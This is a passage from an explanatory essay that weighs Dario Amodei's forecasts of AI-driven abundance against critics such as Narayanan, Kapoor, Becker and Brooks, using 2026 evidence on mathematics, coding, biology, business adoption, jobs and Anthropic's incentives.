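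They decline to say what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, so their forecast is harder to check than Amodei's. But they firmly predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity. This is some evidence against the prediction about persuasion, though giving to charity isn't necessarily against a person's interests.

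*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, objects that AI could be quite unlike earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. This is correct, because we would expect a slow start whether or not AI resembles earlier technologies. Someone who thinks AI will spread faster than electricity still needs a reason, and Amodei gives one only for medicine, where he says people generally get new treatments once they exist. He accepts that fear and regulation have held back other technologies that work, such as nuclear power. He and his critics largely agree about the obstacles but disagree about how soon AI could find ways round them.

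Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, relies more on how the forecasts sound. In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, he describes a faith among technology billionaires that technology can solve every problem, that growth need never stop and that people can escape death. He treats this faith as a promise of salvation, but that comparison, like the jokes about the Rapture, doesn't show whether any particular forecast is true. Becker also argues from physics that engineers can't keep shrinking transistors forever and that people on Mars would face dangerous radiation and poisonous soil. These are good arguments against a city on Mars and against predicting a singularity by extrapolating from past progress. They are much weaker against Amodei's forecast, because he accepts physical limits and leaves out space travel.

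### Brooks keeps score

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who worried about forecasts indistinguishable from magic, has put his own forecasts to a stricter test than most critics have. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up pretty well, though he had been a little too optimistic overall.

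In the middle of 2026, Brooks judged seven more of his predictions ahead of their dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and declared six correct. One was that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Another was that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people wash, use the toilet and get out of bed. He says nobody has reliably demonstrated a robot doing even one of these tasks. The prediction he got wrong was that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026, which he now calls too optimistic.

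Most of the entries say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so a good score partly reflects caution. Brooks made the test harder by also giving some predictions a latest date, and he reports what he missed. He predicted that AI's next big thing would emerge between 2023 and 2027, but had no idea that it would be large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He also did not foresee how fast SpaceX would expand its Falcon 9 launches. The rocket launched 46 times in its first eight years, and eight years later the total had reached 582.

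Brooks (2026) explains why he expects delay in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Even software, which costs almost nothing to copy, typically takes twenty years or more to spread. Technologies that reshaped the world economy did so only after more than fifty years of large-scale use. These arguments are based on mechanism and past cases, and they apply directly to Amodei's hopes for economic growth.

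In the same post, Brooks also objects to how forecasts of abundance sound. He mocks the idea that AI and robots will replace workers and everyone will "somehow, magically, be so rich". When a reader asked whether the cycles might be getting shorter, he compared the reader to people who want to be alive when Jesus returns. But the reader's question was a factual one about how quickly people now adopt new technologies, and Brooks's own figures for Falcon 9 show that adoption can be faster than he expects.

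Much of his best evidence is about humanoid robots, which he says can't recharge themselves or get up after a fall. Amodei's forecast depends on them less than most forecasts do, because the powerful AI he describes would work through computers, directing people or existing laboratory machines. A person or machine would still have to do the physical lab work, such as handling test tubes.

### Mathematics and code

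By early October 2026, AI systems had met the part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI that said it would prove unsolved theorems. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and the company warned that the others could contain errors.

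Anyone who dismissed such results as fantasy in 2022 was wrong, as the superforecasters were about the olympiad. But mathematics faces almost none of the obstacles on Amodei's list. Mathematicians don't need patients or have to wait for cells to grow. Success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence of what AI can do, but much weaker evidence of how fast it can cure diseases.

AI also writes a great deal of software. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei says that in four years it has gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company accepted into its software in May. Anthropic measured this itself, and the figure doesn't show how much the company's output of useful software has grown.

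MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that three economists, Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. The number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a gap like this, because writing code is only one step towards a product that people want.

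Current systems may also fall short of working alone for weeks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a system succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its tests can't reliably measure anything longer. A system that completed only half of such tasks also wouldn't satisfy Amodei's definition.

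### A disputed enzyme

The evidence that AI has made biology faster is weaker. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If the group is right, Claude may have shortened the last part of a long project, but it didn't do four years of work by itself. To know how much time it saved, we would need to know how long the group would have taken without it.

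Even if nobody disputed the credit, one enzyme system couldn't show that major discoveries had gone from one a year to ten. Biologists could test that claim by counting the discoveries each year that met a fixed standard of importance, without knowing whether AI had contributed. A sharp rise would be good evidence for Amodei.

Rentosertib, a drug for a serious lung disease, has taken longer to test than to design. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule, and said it had a candidate in about 18 months, by early 2021. The results of a trial with 71 patients appeared in *Nature Medicine* only in June 2025, and they still needed confirmation in larger trials.

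AI research faces other obstacles besides slow experiments. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. This was computer research, with no cells or patients to wait for, so the agents must have lacked something else, such as judgement about what would count as a good answer. We can't judge from two cases how common that is.

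### Firms and jobs

The social forecasts have the least support so far. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenues above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are based on companies' own reports.

The US Census Bureau asks a broader range of firms whether they use AI. The share that do rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, half of American firms would use AI in a little under five years. That would be quick by Brooks's standards, but a firm can use AI occasionally without changing how it works.

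*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) did not find that AI was displacing workers generally, but it found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI to be 19% below that of their peers. Employers may be using AI instead of hiring beginners, though hiring can also fall for other reasons. In either case, lower employment among young workers isn't abundance. Etzler feared that privately owned machines would push the price of labour down to almost nothing, and Amodei considers income a harder problem than finding meaning without work.

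None of these figures measures whether AI has made poor countries richer or governments fairer. Amodei didn't expect such changes before powerful AI arrived, so their absence in 2026 doesn't refute him. The results in mathematics aren't evidence that these changes are coming, either.

### Warnings and money

Amodei has since written more about danger than about abundance. In January 2026 he published "The Adolescence of Technology". In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amodei's complaint that earlier warnings about AI used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". So he objects to a science-fiction tone in warnings as well as in promises. He still thought people were "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than in 2023.

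On 12 September 2026 he went further in "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slowing the development of the most advanced systems. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed unilaterally to letting evaluators in. This is consistent with his 2024 essay, in which he called the risks the only thing standing between people and a good future. But if companies slow down, powerful AI will arrive later, and so will everything he expects to follow from it.

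He also wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If he is right, Narayanan and Kapoor would, by their own account, have to be less confident. Anthropic's figures give him some support. The company says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. But people still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

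Anthropic has a financial interest in both hopeful and alarming forecasts, because promising that AI will cure cancer and warning that it could be catastrophic both make its product look powerful to investors. Quartz read the January essay partly as a "positioning statement" for the company. Amodei had acknowledged the problem in 2024, when he wrote that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting what one has invested in.

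A reader should give little weight to his confidence alone, because the head of an AI company has reason to sound confident whether or not he is right. But his motives don't affect how long a clinical trial takes, and his critics have interests too. Brooks founded a company that sells warehouse robots, and Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book. Asking who produced each number is more useful. Anthropic's figures for its own code and research need an outside check, whereas the economists who found only 30% more software releases weren't measuring their own product.
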